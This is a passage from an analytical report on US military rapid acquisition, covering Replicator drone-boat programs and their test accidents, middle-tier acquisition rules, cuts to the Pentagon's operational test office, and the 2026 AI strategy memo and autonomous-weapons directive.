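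The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under US Special Operations Command. DroneXL described the move as an attempt to speed up the work before 2027, which gave the effort a new target date. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, called the effort "very much alive" in December 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it was concentrating on larger drones and that Paparo's forces were testing it in simulations and in live exercises at secure sites. By May 2026, according to Defense One (2026), the emphasis had shifted from hardware to software and the group was more firmly established as an institution than Replicator had ever been.

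### How the Navy bought its small boats

The Navy's most numerous small drone boat is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot aluminum vessel. Its builder, BlackSea Technologies, says it can reach about 45 mph, travel about 1,000 miles on a tank of diesel and carry 1,000 pounds of equipment. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that a person can steer it with a video game-style controller or let it run autonomously. BlackSea grew out of a Baltimore engineering firm called Maritime Applied Physics Corporation.

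The Navy began buying GARCs before Replicator existed. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, the contract dates from September 2022, when it covered five boats and was worth about $2 million. In July 2023 the Navy added $9.9 million from a Pentagon fund that helps small companies move quickly from development to production. That work was expected to be completed in January 2025, according to the award notice in Defense Daily. After several increases, the contract could be worth up to $225 million.

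Replicator probably helped turn this small order into a large one. Defense Daily's *BlackSea Unveils its Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Bid For U.S. Navy* calls the GARC a "Replicator vessel", and Scott's complaint about a forced purchase concerned boats of this size. But the Navy does not mention Replicator in its description of the program, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said some maritime systems in Replicator's first group would stay classified.

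The Navy also wanted a second supplier. In January 2024, DIU opened a fast-track competition for inexpensive drone boats as part of Replicator and received more than 100 applications. The model the Navy calls sUSV Next probably came from that competition, since DIU selected its prototype that July through the same kind of process.

| Date | Replicator | Drone boats |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | | The Navy orders five GARCs |
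| July 2023 | Hicks's staff plan the initiative | The Navy adds rapid-purchase money for more GARCs |
| August 2023 | Hicks announces the goal | |
| December 2023 | Hicks approves the first systems | |
| July 2024 | | The Navy awards a GARC production contract; DIU selects the sUSV Next prototype |
| August 2024 | Hicks denies that Replicator is concurrency | A drone boat has an accident in Baltimore |
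| November 2024 | The Pentagon announces the second group, with control software | DIU declares the sUSV Next prototype a success |
| January 2025 | Hicks leaves office | Low-rate production of sUSV Next begins |
| June and July 2025 | | A drone boat capsizes a towboat; two drone boats collide |
| August 2025 | The 24 months end | |

### The Baltimore accident

The Coast Guard's investigation of the August 2024 accident, known as VICAR 602, found that someone had switched off the boat's collision avoidance. It also found that the operating crew had gone from three people to two, that an untrained intern had been left in control, and that nobody had made a notification for the site.

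Two of these findings resemble the Tempe crash, in which Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking and removed the second operator. In both cases, people weakened an automatic protection and reduced the number of humans who could make up for it. Testers can have good reasons to turn off collision avoidance, such as to see how another part of the software behaves. But the operator then becomes the main defense against a collision, so an untrained person should not be in control.

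A notification can protect people even when the crew and the software both fail, because those who know that a drone boat is running nearby can keep clear of it or ask for the test to be moved.

The Coast Guard's report does not list the schedule as a cause. A company might run tests with fewer people because it is in a hurry, but it might also do so because it is short of staff, saving money or careless. To connect the smaller crew to the schedule, an investigator would need a message or testimony showing that someone cut the crew to test more boats sooner.

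The published record does not establish that the boat was built for Replicator either. BlackSea builds GARCs in Baltimore and tests them in the harbor, so the boat may well have been a GARC. If it was, the dates suggest it was not built for Replicator. The Navy placed its 2022 order and added to it in July 2023, both before Hicks announced the initiative, and it awarded the production contract only a month before the accident. A GARC already on the water in August 2024 was probably bought with the earlier money. That money also came from a fund meant to speed up fielding, so the boat could have been part of a fast purchase outside Replicator.

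The accident is therefore good evidence that people were testing drone boats under weak supervision while the Navy was preparing to buy many more, but it is not evidence that Replicator's deadline caused the weak supervision.

### A capsized towboat and a collision

On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and overturned it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

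The Navy ended the test early. A spokesperson for its information warfare command told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The spokesperson did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. All participants immediately paused work to review safety, and the Navy said it was adding safety procedures. It would not confirm that the drone was a GARC. Reuters later identified the drone as a BlackSea boat, citing four people familiar with the matter.

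A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled in a separate test off the California coast. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a republished Reuters investigation, says BlackSea built one of the boats and its rival Saronic built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before it rode up over a gray one that was adrift.

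A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error. One problem was a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Such failures help explain why the boats are harder to make safe than their simple hulls suggest. People mostly steer Ukraine's drone boats, which cost about $250,000 each, by remote control. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without a person directing each one, and it wants to combine boats and software from competing companies, even though products that work separately can fail when connected.

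After the collision, DIU indefinitely suspended a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Neither DIU nor the Pentagon explained the suspension, and it does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident. Toby Magsig, who runs L3Harris's autonomous software business, said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson said the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach" between operators and industry.

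The spokesperson had a point, because people test prototypes to find faults, and a collision between two empty boats on a test range can reveal one with little harm. The towboat accident was more serious because it endangered a person. Calling a drone attritable does not make the people around it expendable, and a low price may tempt buyers to accept failures that they would never allow in a crewed vessel. The Navy responded to the June accident by stopping work and adding procedures. Reuters does not say whether the crews in the July test were working under those procedures.

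The Navy's boat buyers had reasons to feel pressed that summer. The July test, meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, took place about a month before Replicator's deadline. The Navy had recently fired the admiral in charge of the unit that bought the boats, after investigators substantiated a complaint against him. At a July meeting, Deputy Defense Secretary Steven Feinberg questioned whether some of its boats were capable enough and worth the money. The unit was under review and could have been closed.

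T. X. Hammes, a specialist in autonomous weapons at the Atlantic Council, told Reuters that the Navy was used to taking years over a decision and "now suddenly you're asking them to move fast." He was commenting on the Navy's program as a whole, and none of Reuters' sources said that anyone had skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Schedule pressure is a plausible but undocumented explanation for the two California accidents, as it is for Baltimore.

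### Production before the boats could work together

There is better evidence that the Navy bought the boats while still finding out what they could do. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) gives the dates for sUSV Next. DIU selected a prototype in July 2024 and declared it a success in November, after it had passed tests of its handling at sea and autonomous navigation. The Navy's acquisition chief approved further production in January 2025, and low-rate production began the same month. In May the Navy awarded a large production contract.

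The Navy lists cooperation among several boats as one of the prototype's capabilities, but does not list it among the assessments that led to the production decision. DIU bought eight more prototypes for a separate project on controlling mixed groups of drones. The July collision happened in a test with boats from two companies, using technology that DIU had acquired. Production of sUSV Next had begun about six months earlier.

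The GARC followed a similar course. EurAsian Times' *Killer Of Enemy Warships* reported that the Navy had decided to increase production to 32 boats a month. Navy Leaders' *US Navy Chief Watches GARC USV Demonstration* (2025), published four days after the towboat accident, said two Navy squadrons were already using GARCs and the boats had taken part in a real operation. In late August the Navy still described itself as "experimenting" with the GARC and was still developing autonomy software for the boat with DIU and other partners.

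This is concurrency in the ordinary sense. Hicks's August 2024 denial is persuasive about how officials approved systems, but it does not fit the boats well. The order in which Replicator chose its systems made the overlap more likely. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) lists software to make the drones more autonomous and resilient as part of the second group. Hicks and Sherman date her approval of that group to the summer of 2024, about a year before the deadline. That left roughly half of the 24 months for the hardest technical task, getting different drones to act together.

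The overlap may do less harm here than it did with the missile interceptors, which needed new parts. If a drone boat's fault is in its software, engineers may be able to fix every boat remotely without taking any apart. A boat that cannot yet operate in a swarm is still useful alone or under remote control. The Navy could therefore keep a promise of safe use by forbidding swarms until testers finish, like the program in the earlier illustration that fields a system for only some of its missions.

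A mistake in shared software, however, affects every boat at once, and a factory making 32 boats a month adds almost 200 to the fleet in half a year. The usefulness of a ban on swarms would depend on whether commanders kept to it in a crisis, when they would most want large numbers of boats.

### A faster buying cycle after the accidents

The Navy responded to its trouble with small boats by planning to cut all the money for them in 2025, according to Scott, rather than by asking for more time. Congress instead gave about $5 billion to unmanned vessels of all kinds. At the April 2026 hearing, senators from both parties were more worried about delay than about accidents.

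Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets the Navy's requirements for surface ships, said the fleet needed a faster cycle than "traditional prototyping and testing can provide." Rebecca Gassler, who took charge of the Navy's robotic systems in December 2025, said the Navy's difficulty was no longer engineering but adopting new technology quickly enough. Her office had canceled a program for medium-sized boats that would have spent another 12 to 18 months on prototypes. In its place she had opened a marketplace where companies offer finished boats, demonstrate them and compete for production contracts. She expected the change to put boats in the fleet at least a year earlier.

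Since the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, her office had also bought boats from two companies "right off the line", and some had arrived within a week. GARCs were among the drones the Navy used in the campaign. Militarnyi's *US Deploys GARC Naval Drones in Middle East* reported that they had patrolled for more than 450 hours and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles. Those totals show that the boats could do useful work away from a test range, but they also imply an average speed of about 5 knots, far below the top speed of nearly 40. They are therefore weak evidence of how safely the boats behave when moving fast among other vessels.

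Buying finished products can be safer than rushing an unfinished design. A company that has to demonstrate a working boat before it gets a contract has an incentive to fix faults at its own expense, and Gassler told the senators that the companies' boats would still go through testing. The protection this gives depends on what the Navy tests. Reuters' source traced part of the trouble in California to the connection between a boat and another company's software. A company could successfully demonstrate its own boat with its own software without exposing that kind of fault. The Navy would have to test the boats in the combinations it intends to use, and those tests come after it has bought the parts.

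## Rapid prototyping programs and independent testing

The Navy bought its small drone boats with special funds and through fast-track competitions. The Pentagon also has a standing legal route for fast purchases, called the middle tier of acquisition, and by February 2026 the armed services had roughly 110 efforts using it. A program on this route still has to show that its system works, but the law does not require an independent office to approve the tests. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut the staff of the office best placed to examine those tests.

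### What the middle tier skips and what it keeps

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in November 2015, in section 804 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. MITRE's *Middle Tier Acquisition NDAA Language* reproduces the original text, which required the Pentagon to write guidance for programs that should take two to five years. In December 2024, Congress moved the rules into permanent law in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code.

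The law provides for two kinds of program, rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Rapid prototyping may use new technology, and its objective is to field a prototype within five years that works in an operational demonstration and leaves troops with something they can use. Rapid fielding is for proven technology that needs little further development, and its objective is to begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years.

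Middle-tier programs are exempt from Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's general policy on buying weapons, and from the manual for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Joint Staff's process for reviewing what the military needs. Instead of using that process, officials must approve a requirement within six months. Program managers may seek a quick waiver of any regulation that adds cost or delay "with little or no value", and may ask Congress to waive a statute for the same reason. They can also trade requirements against cost and schedule in coordination with users and testers.

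Rapid programs must still demonstrate their systems. A prototyping program needs a process for evaluating its prototype in an operational environment, and a fielding program needs one for evaluating its product "for current operational purposes." The law does not specify a number of trials or name an outside evaluator. An autonomous weapon must also meet the testing rules in Directive 3000.09.

By law, the Pentagon's test office must approve operational test plans for major defense acquisition programs, the formal category for the costliest weapons. Congress excluded middle-tier programs, which include rapid prototyping, from that category, even when they are expensive enough to qualify. The test office can put a middle-tier program on its oversight list, but the law doesn't require it to.

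The five-year limit is also flexible. The law calls it an objective, and once a program has fielded something usable, its service may let it continue for any number of further five-year periods. The five years can also start after a program enters the rapid prototyping route. The Army put the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, on that route in 2018. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon started the program's five years in 2021, when the Army first committed money to it.

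### Immature technology and the five-year limit

GAO published that assessment in July 2026. It covered 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, 23 of them on the middle tier. The department planned to invest at least $49 billion in those 23, nearly half of it in Space Force programs.

GAO rates technology readiness on a nine-level scale. It calls a technology mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. It accepts level 6 for satellites because a realistic demonstration would have to take place in space. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technology, some of it at level 3 or 4, meaning it had worked only in a laboratory. Eight of the programs in this analysis were still in the middle tier in 2026, and seven of them still had immature technology. There are 23 current programs, so that figure does not describe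 the whole group.

Another 11 programs started without identifying their critical technologies, which are the new technologies a system needs to do its job. The Army identified the XM30's critical technologies seven years after putting the program on the rapid prototyping route, and then found that several were immature. Until a program identifies these technologies, nobody can estimate well how much testing the system will need.

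Pentagon policy is vague enough to allow this. It excludes programs that mainly develop technology, but it also lets programs use the route to mature a capability faster. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start or have programs develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed, but it had also agreed to many earlier GAO recommendations on product development and not fully carried them out.

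The F-15EX fighter entered the middle tier with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. Two hypersonic missile programs with immature technology delayed leaving the middle tier by at least a year. A program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber now expects its first usable aircraft 14 years after joining. The comparison supports GAO's advice, but the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, so it would probably have been easier to finish on time whatever the policy on new technology.

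GAO had reported the same pattern in June 2024, when it found that most rapid prototyping programs planned to continue beyond five years through a series of further efforts. For major programs outside the middle tier, the average time from start to first usable capability rose from 10 years in May 2019 to about 12 in June 2025, despite a 2020 overhaul meant to speed them up.

The deadline usually slipped in these programs. GAO found late systems and efforts that ended without delivering anything, but did not report that managers had skipped tests to finish within five years. Testing seemed to come under more pressure in the major programs, eight of which postponed steps such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision in the past year without changing the date they expected to have a usable system. GAO thinks those dates will slip too. If they hold, testers will have less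 time, as they did in the hypothetical program whose development ran five months late.

### The Orca submarine

Orca is an uncrewed submarine, about the size of a railroad car, that the Navy wants for laying mines. The Navy began it in fiscal year 2017 as a research effort to meet an emerging need, with prototypes that would go to the fleet. Its purpose therefore resembles that of rapid prototyping, but its legal status differs, and GAO does not class it as a middle-tier program.

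To save time, the Navy used software that Boeing had already written for an earlier vehicle, Echo Voyager. But the program had trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth, and it fell about five years behind schedule. The Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025. It expects the other four by January 2027, more than a year later than the date GAO reported in 2025.

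The Navy accepted the first prototype before everything in the contract was ready. Officials told GAO that they gained more by testing it at sea than by waiting for the last components. Testing early is a reasonable way to use a prototype because it exposes faults while Boeing is still building the others, though the Navy may have to repeat some of the tests once the missing parts are in place. Despite the late delivery, the Navy still plans to demonstrate the vehicles at sea and train on them before fielding them.

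The Navy reported that the software shortcut left it dependent on Boeing for every change, with no rights to the software's data and no way to see how the software worked. In 2020 the Pentagon promised that its staff would understand the AI they used and be able to audit its methods. The Navy made its choice about three years earlier, and Orca's software may not all count as AI. To the extent that the promise applies, the Navy could hardly keep it for software it could not inspect. There is direct evidence that the Navy made this decision to save time, although GAO reports no accident or fault as a result. The Navy now plans to buy more rights from Boeing.

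GAO's main complaint about Orca is that it took too long. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (GAO, 2026), the public version of a classified March 2025 report, concluded that the Navy had researched autonomous systems for several decades but rarely turned them into purchasing programs. Senior leaders and their priorities changed. Separate offices handled aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, and in each, drones competed for money with traditional ships and planes. The Navy also fixed the requirements for Orca and for a large surface drone at the outset, so it could not easily adapt them as needs changed.

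GAO warned that without rapid action the Navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs. It did not list excessive testing among the main causes. It wanted the Navy to manage its autonomous systems as one group, clarify officials' responsibilities and develop them in repeated rounds with feedback from users. The Navy agreed orally and has since put one executive in charge, though it paused all new decisions and contracts for robotic systems in September 2025 while planning the change.

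### Counting the cut to the Pentagon test office

Congress established the Pentagon test office in 1983, after testing had missed serious faults in a series of weapons or found them late. A letter from Senator Warren and other members of Congress (2026) cites the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun as examples.

The armed services run their own operational tests. The test office checks how they do so and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. A bad report does not stop a weapon from going forward, so the office's influence comes from recording faults where others can read about them. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* (2011) found that only 26 of the 52 systems on which the office had reported to Congress since 2006 met their reliability targets. The Pentagon canceled none of the 52.

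On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He also ended its contractor support within seven days. Published accounts of the cut range from about half the office to 80 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| What is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
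|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian positions, against positions left | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, as reported in 2025 | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorized civilian positions after a partial recovery | 126 | 45 | 64% |

The figures of 126 and 106 come from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which summarized a GAO report. The 94 people in the testing office were 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The planned 46 were 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. Military Times (2026) reported that the office was back up to 45 civilian positions by September 2025.

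Two discrepancies remain. Breaking Defense reported 106 filled civilian positions, while Air Force Times reported 82 civilians, possibly because the counts come from different dates. In the accessible version of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the May 2025 entries in a table of positions by area add up to 89, not 126, although the later entries do add up to 30 and 45. Military Times reported that the reorganization abolished two directorates, which may account for some of the missing positions, but GAO gives no explanation.

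None of these counts includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put their number at 100 to 200. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, told the magazine that the cut amounted to 80 percent of the office's manpower, apparently counting contractors.

The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense gave 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows it as the number after them.) Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged with other programs or been canceled. Others left because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The list shrank by 35 percent, but authorized civilian positions fell by 64 percent even after the partial recovery, so the number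 of programs per position rose from about two to nearly four.

### Fifteen of roughly 110

In fiscal year 2024, the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of middle-tier programs. Military Times, citing GAO's findings, reported that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active efforts as of February 2026. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some required operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests show how well a system survives an attack and how much damage its own weapons do.

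This was a warning about what the services could do, and GAO did not identify a program that had done it. The figure of 15 does not prove that one had, because many of the other efforts may be small ones that the law never required the office to oversee. Attributing the low number to the staff cut would also require knowing how many efforts the office oversaw before the cut.

The warning is still plausible because a service can develop a costly weapon on the middle tier without the test office's approval of its test plan, give the prototypes to troops and continue for another five years. It would need no waiver and would not depart from the rule on independent approval, because that rule would never have applied. The missile interceptors went into service through a similar gap.

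The action officers also told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times mentioned electronic warfare, which includes jamming, as one such field. For about two months the officers had trouble getting test data because the contractor that managed it had stopped work. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Troops have always received imperfect weapons, but commanders can plan around a flaw they know about, such as a drone losing contact under jamming.

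GAO made no recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs. Congress ordered the test office to report on the effects of its reorganization within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026. The lawmakers' letter says that by July 31 all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

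GAO's work on these programs mostly measures cost, delay, technical readiness and oversight. It does not count injuries, crashes or combat failures, and its annual assessment leaves out classified programs, so its figures cannot show whether middle-tier systems are more dangerous than others. A program outside the test office's oversight may have been tested very well by its own service, and a late program may be late because someone insisted on finishing a test. Military Times noted that GAO had confirmed no case of troops receiving a system with an undetected problem. This is only slightly reassuring, because a smaller test office is less likely to find such a case.

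### The case for a smaller test office

Hegseth's memo called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed weapons delivery. The services already have their own test organizations. The Pentagon said the change would place "greater trust" in them and return the office to the oversight role that Congress intended. The Pentagon also expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

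Some people who value the office accept part of this argument. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but burdensome, and that its scope had grown enough for some cuts to make sense. Zacharias, who strongly opposed the cut, acknowledged that the office did many things the law did not specify, such as looking for new testing methods.

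There is also some reason to trust the services' testers, since the Navy's own testers openly criticized the V-22's incomplete test program. But someone still has to act on what candid testers find. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test center had enough influence to get problems fixed. He said the Pentagon office's reports put pressure on the services because Congress and the press paid attention to them. The lawmakers' letter also refers to cuts to the services' own testing capabilities, which would leave the Pentagon with less to rely on.

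The expected budget savings are plausible, since the office had already spent about $389 million that fiscal year. Whether shrinking the office saves money overall depends on what the smaller office misses. One design problem, discovered late in the newer missile interceptor, raised the cost of flight tests by more than the reduction is expected to save in two years. That example doesn't show how many late discoveries the office prevents, because the office was at full strength then and did not prevent this one.

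Hegseth made the wider argument in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a program wastes money or fails, and operational risk is the danger to forces in the field. The argument works if the main danger to troops is having no weapon, but it is weaker if the weapon may fail, because skipping a test then increases both risks. Judging which situation applies requires some idea of how well the weapon works, which operational testing is meant to provide.

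### Does testing make programs late?

Program managers had complained about testing long before Hegseth's memo, and in 2011 the Pentagon examined the complaint. Ashton Carter, then its top weapons buyer, and Michael Gilmore, then head of the test office, signed a memo that June about a review of 40 late programs. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reported that problems found during testing had delayed 37 of them. Testing itself had delayed only seven and was not the main cause of delay in any of those, according to ExecutiveGov.

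In its annual report for 2011, the test office covered 67 major programs that had run late or exceeded a legal limit on cost growth. In 56, the system had performed poorly in tests. Only eight had trouble carrying out the tests, for instance because a range or instruments were not available. One program was late solely because of a test. The Army unit assigned to try out a battlefield communications system deployed, which delayed the test by a year.

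DOT&E repeated the exercise with 115 late programs in *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). Some programs were delayed for more than one reason, so the numbers below overlap.

| Cause of delay | Programs, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Poor performance discovered in tests | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Trouble carrying out the tests | 26 |

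All 26 programs that had trouble with the tests themselves also had another cause of delay. Sixteen of the 26 were Navy programs, and their trouble was often that a ship or target was unavailable. Testing can delay a program in this way, and the remedy is to provide more ships and targets.

The test office had an interest in clearing itself, and it helped decide which delays to blame on the system. A manager might also object that fixing a failure takes months even when the tested requirement was pointless. Carter's signature and evidence from GAO both reduce the suspicion of bias, since Carter was in charge of buying weapons and GAO does not run tests. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the services which of 454 programs overseen between 2010 and 2014 had been in serious disputes with the test office. They identified 42, about 9 percent, and GAO concluded that the disputes had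 limited effects on cost and schedule.

These studies measured delay against a published schedule that already allowed time for tests. They show that testing mostly does not make programs miss their planned dates, but not that a program would take just as long without tests. A manager who drops a test saves the time it would have taken and, if the system has a fault, the time needed to fix it, but troops then receive a system with that fault. A manager with a fixed date is right that testing takes time, but the largest time savings from skipping tests come from leaving faults undiscovered.

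In the 2011 report, 50 percent of programs that scheduled time to correct faults met their reliability targets, compared with 22 percent of those that scheduled none. Better-run programs may be more likely to schedule repairs, so the repair time may not explain the whole difference.

A program can also field a system early and still disclose what testers do not yet know. When troops will use a weapon in combat before its operational testing is complete, Congress requires the test office to submit an early fielding report. The office wrote four in fiscal year 2011, including one on the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It sent the reports to the services to inform their decisions and to commanders to explain what each system could and could not do. The office also described quick but rigorous tests of urgently needed equipment that year, including two models of armed drone.

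No comparable study covers middle-tier programs, and most older studies predate that route. The newest evidence, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that managers still often blamed late deliveries on problems discovered in testing. According to GAO, testing usually exposes plans that were too optimistic from the start. GAO also criticized the Pentagon for often involving testers too late to influence the design, so that they find faults when repairs are slow and expensive.

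GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the Pentagon and the services involve testers in planning programs and test repeatedly as designs develop. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, before GAO published the report, Hegseth ordered the department to modernize its test facilities and reduce test oversight. In their August 2026 letter, the lawmakers said that the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13.

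## The 2026 AI strategy and the rules on autonomous weapons

Hegseth's order to reduce test oversight was part of the acquisition reform he announced in November 2025, which covered weapons of every kind. He argued that the department should risk more failed programs so that troops would face less danger. Two months later he applied similar reasoning to AI. The department issued three memos on AI, data and innovation on January 9, 2026, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. In June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. Senior officials in 2026 thus set out to change the rules for the sake of speed, whereas NASA had kept its specification that no foam should come off the tank while managers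 accepted foam strikes.

### Deadlines and speed measures

In his AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth told every part of the department to become "AI-first." (Department of War is a secondary name for the Defense Department under a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) He started seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help commanders from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years."

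Most of the memo's orders came with a date.

| Order | Due |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency names three more projects to speed up | February 8, 2026 |
| Each component submits a plan for hiring AI staff | March 10 |
| The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | April 9 |
| AI contracts include a term allowing "any lawful use" | July 8 |
| Intended users demonstrate each of the seven projects | July 9 |
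| The department can deploy the newest commercial models | Within 30 days of each public release |

The 30-day deadline starts again with every new model. Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that needs longer may lose the contract. He made no exception for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon is changed after its first operational testing, to show that critical safety features still work. A program that put a commercial model inside a weapon and replaced it at this pace would have to repeat those tests each time, in the time left from the 30 days after installation and security approval. Many of the models will do office work, which the directive does not cover, so the conflict is narrower than the memo's wording suggests.

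Project leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the department's AI work, measures how quickly the seven projects deploy and update their systems. It also ranks the additional projects "by speed and impact." Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions.

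Hegseth did not ask for a measure of how often systems fail or which tests they have passed. Officials could count failures under "mission impact", but the memo does not require it. A project leader who spends a month correcting a fault will therefore report worse speed figures and may have no safety figure to include with them. Uber's self-driving unit found that some of its measures of progress had created perverse incentives, and the memo's measures could do the same.

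### Testing and "imperfect alignment"

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," but he did not define the term. AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. If he meant it that way, he was accepting a greater chance that military AI would do things nobody wanted. Elsewhere in the memo, though, he used "aligned" and "aligns" to mean consistent with policy. He may instead have been making a familiar complaint about bureaucracy, that offices should not all have to agree before one of them acts.

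On either reading, he did not estimate the two risks or distinguish between uses. A late translation tool and a late missile defense have very different consequences, as do a mistranslated memo and a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

His treatment of testing is also ambiguous. He called for the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. Read strictly, this means removing obstacles to testing. More test ranges and targets would help, since shortages of ships and targets had delayed some of the Navy's tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing itself slows the department down. Program managers will probably read it that way, because Hegseth had ordered a reduction in test oversight two months earlier. Michael also emphasized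 speed in public, saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Hegseth also told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Michael is responsible for this board and also receives the monthly reports on speed. The holder of his post is one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development. After the loss of *Columbia*, investigators recommended the opposite arrangement, in which people who were not responsible for the launch date would decide on waivers.

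The board could still improve on earlier programs, whose shortfalls went unrecorded, by writing down each waiver and the reason for it. An auditor could then find out who accepted the risk. But Hegseth did not require the board to publish its decisions or to consult the Pentagon test office, which had lost most of its civilian positions the year before.

### What became of the 2020 principles

Hegseth's memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the five ethical principles of 2020, which he neither repealed nor reaffirmed. Its passage on "Responsible AI", the department's usual label for work on the principles, appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." In it, he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. The passage does not address whether a system is reliable or whether staff can audit it or switch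 it off.

At the end of that passage, Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. Although he never named the principles, the office could use this order to rewrite the guidance that puts them into practice. Until that happens, the principles stand. They still bind new weapons programs through the 2023 directive, as Breaking Defense noted.

The five principles are under uneven pressure. The "reliable" principle depends on testing throughout a system's service life, so it suffers most if managers treat tests as an obstacle. The "equitable" principle covers unintended bias, such as a target-recognition model mistaking one kind of civilian truck for a missile launcher, and correcting that bias would make the weapon more accurate. Hegseth did not forbid such work, but he wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department,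 and a cautious official might now avoid any project with "bias" in its title. In the memo, Hegseth does not dispute the "governable" principle's promise that people can switch a system off.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House text required Hegseth to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review the directive every year after that. Officials and journalists have sometimes called this order a review, which leaves out the required update.

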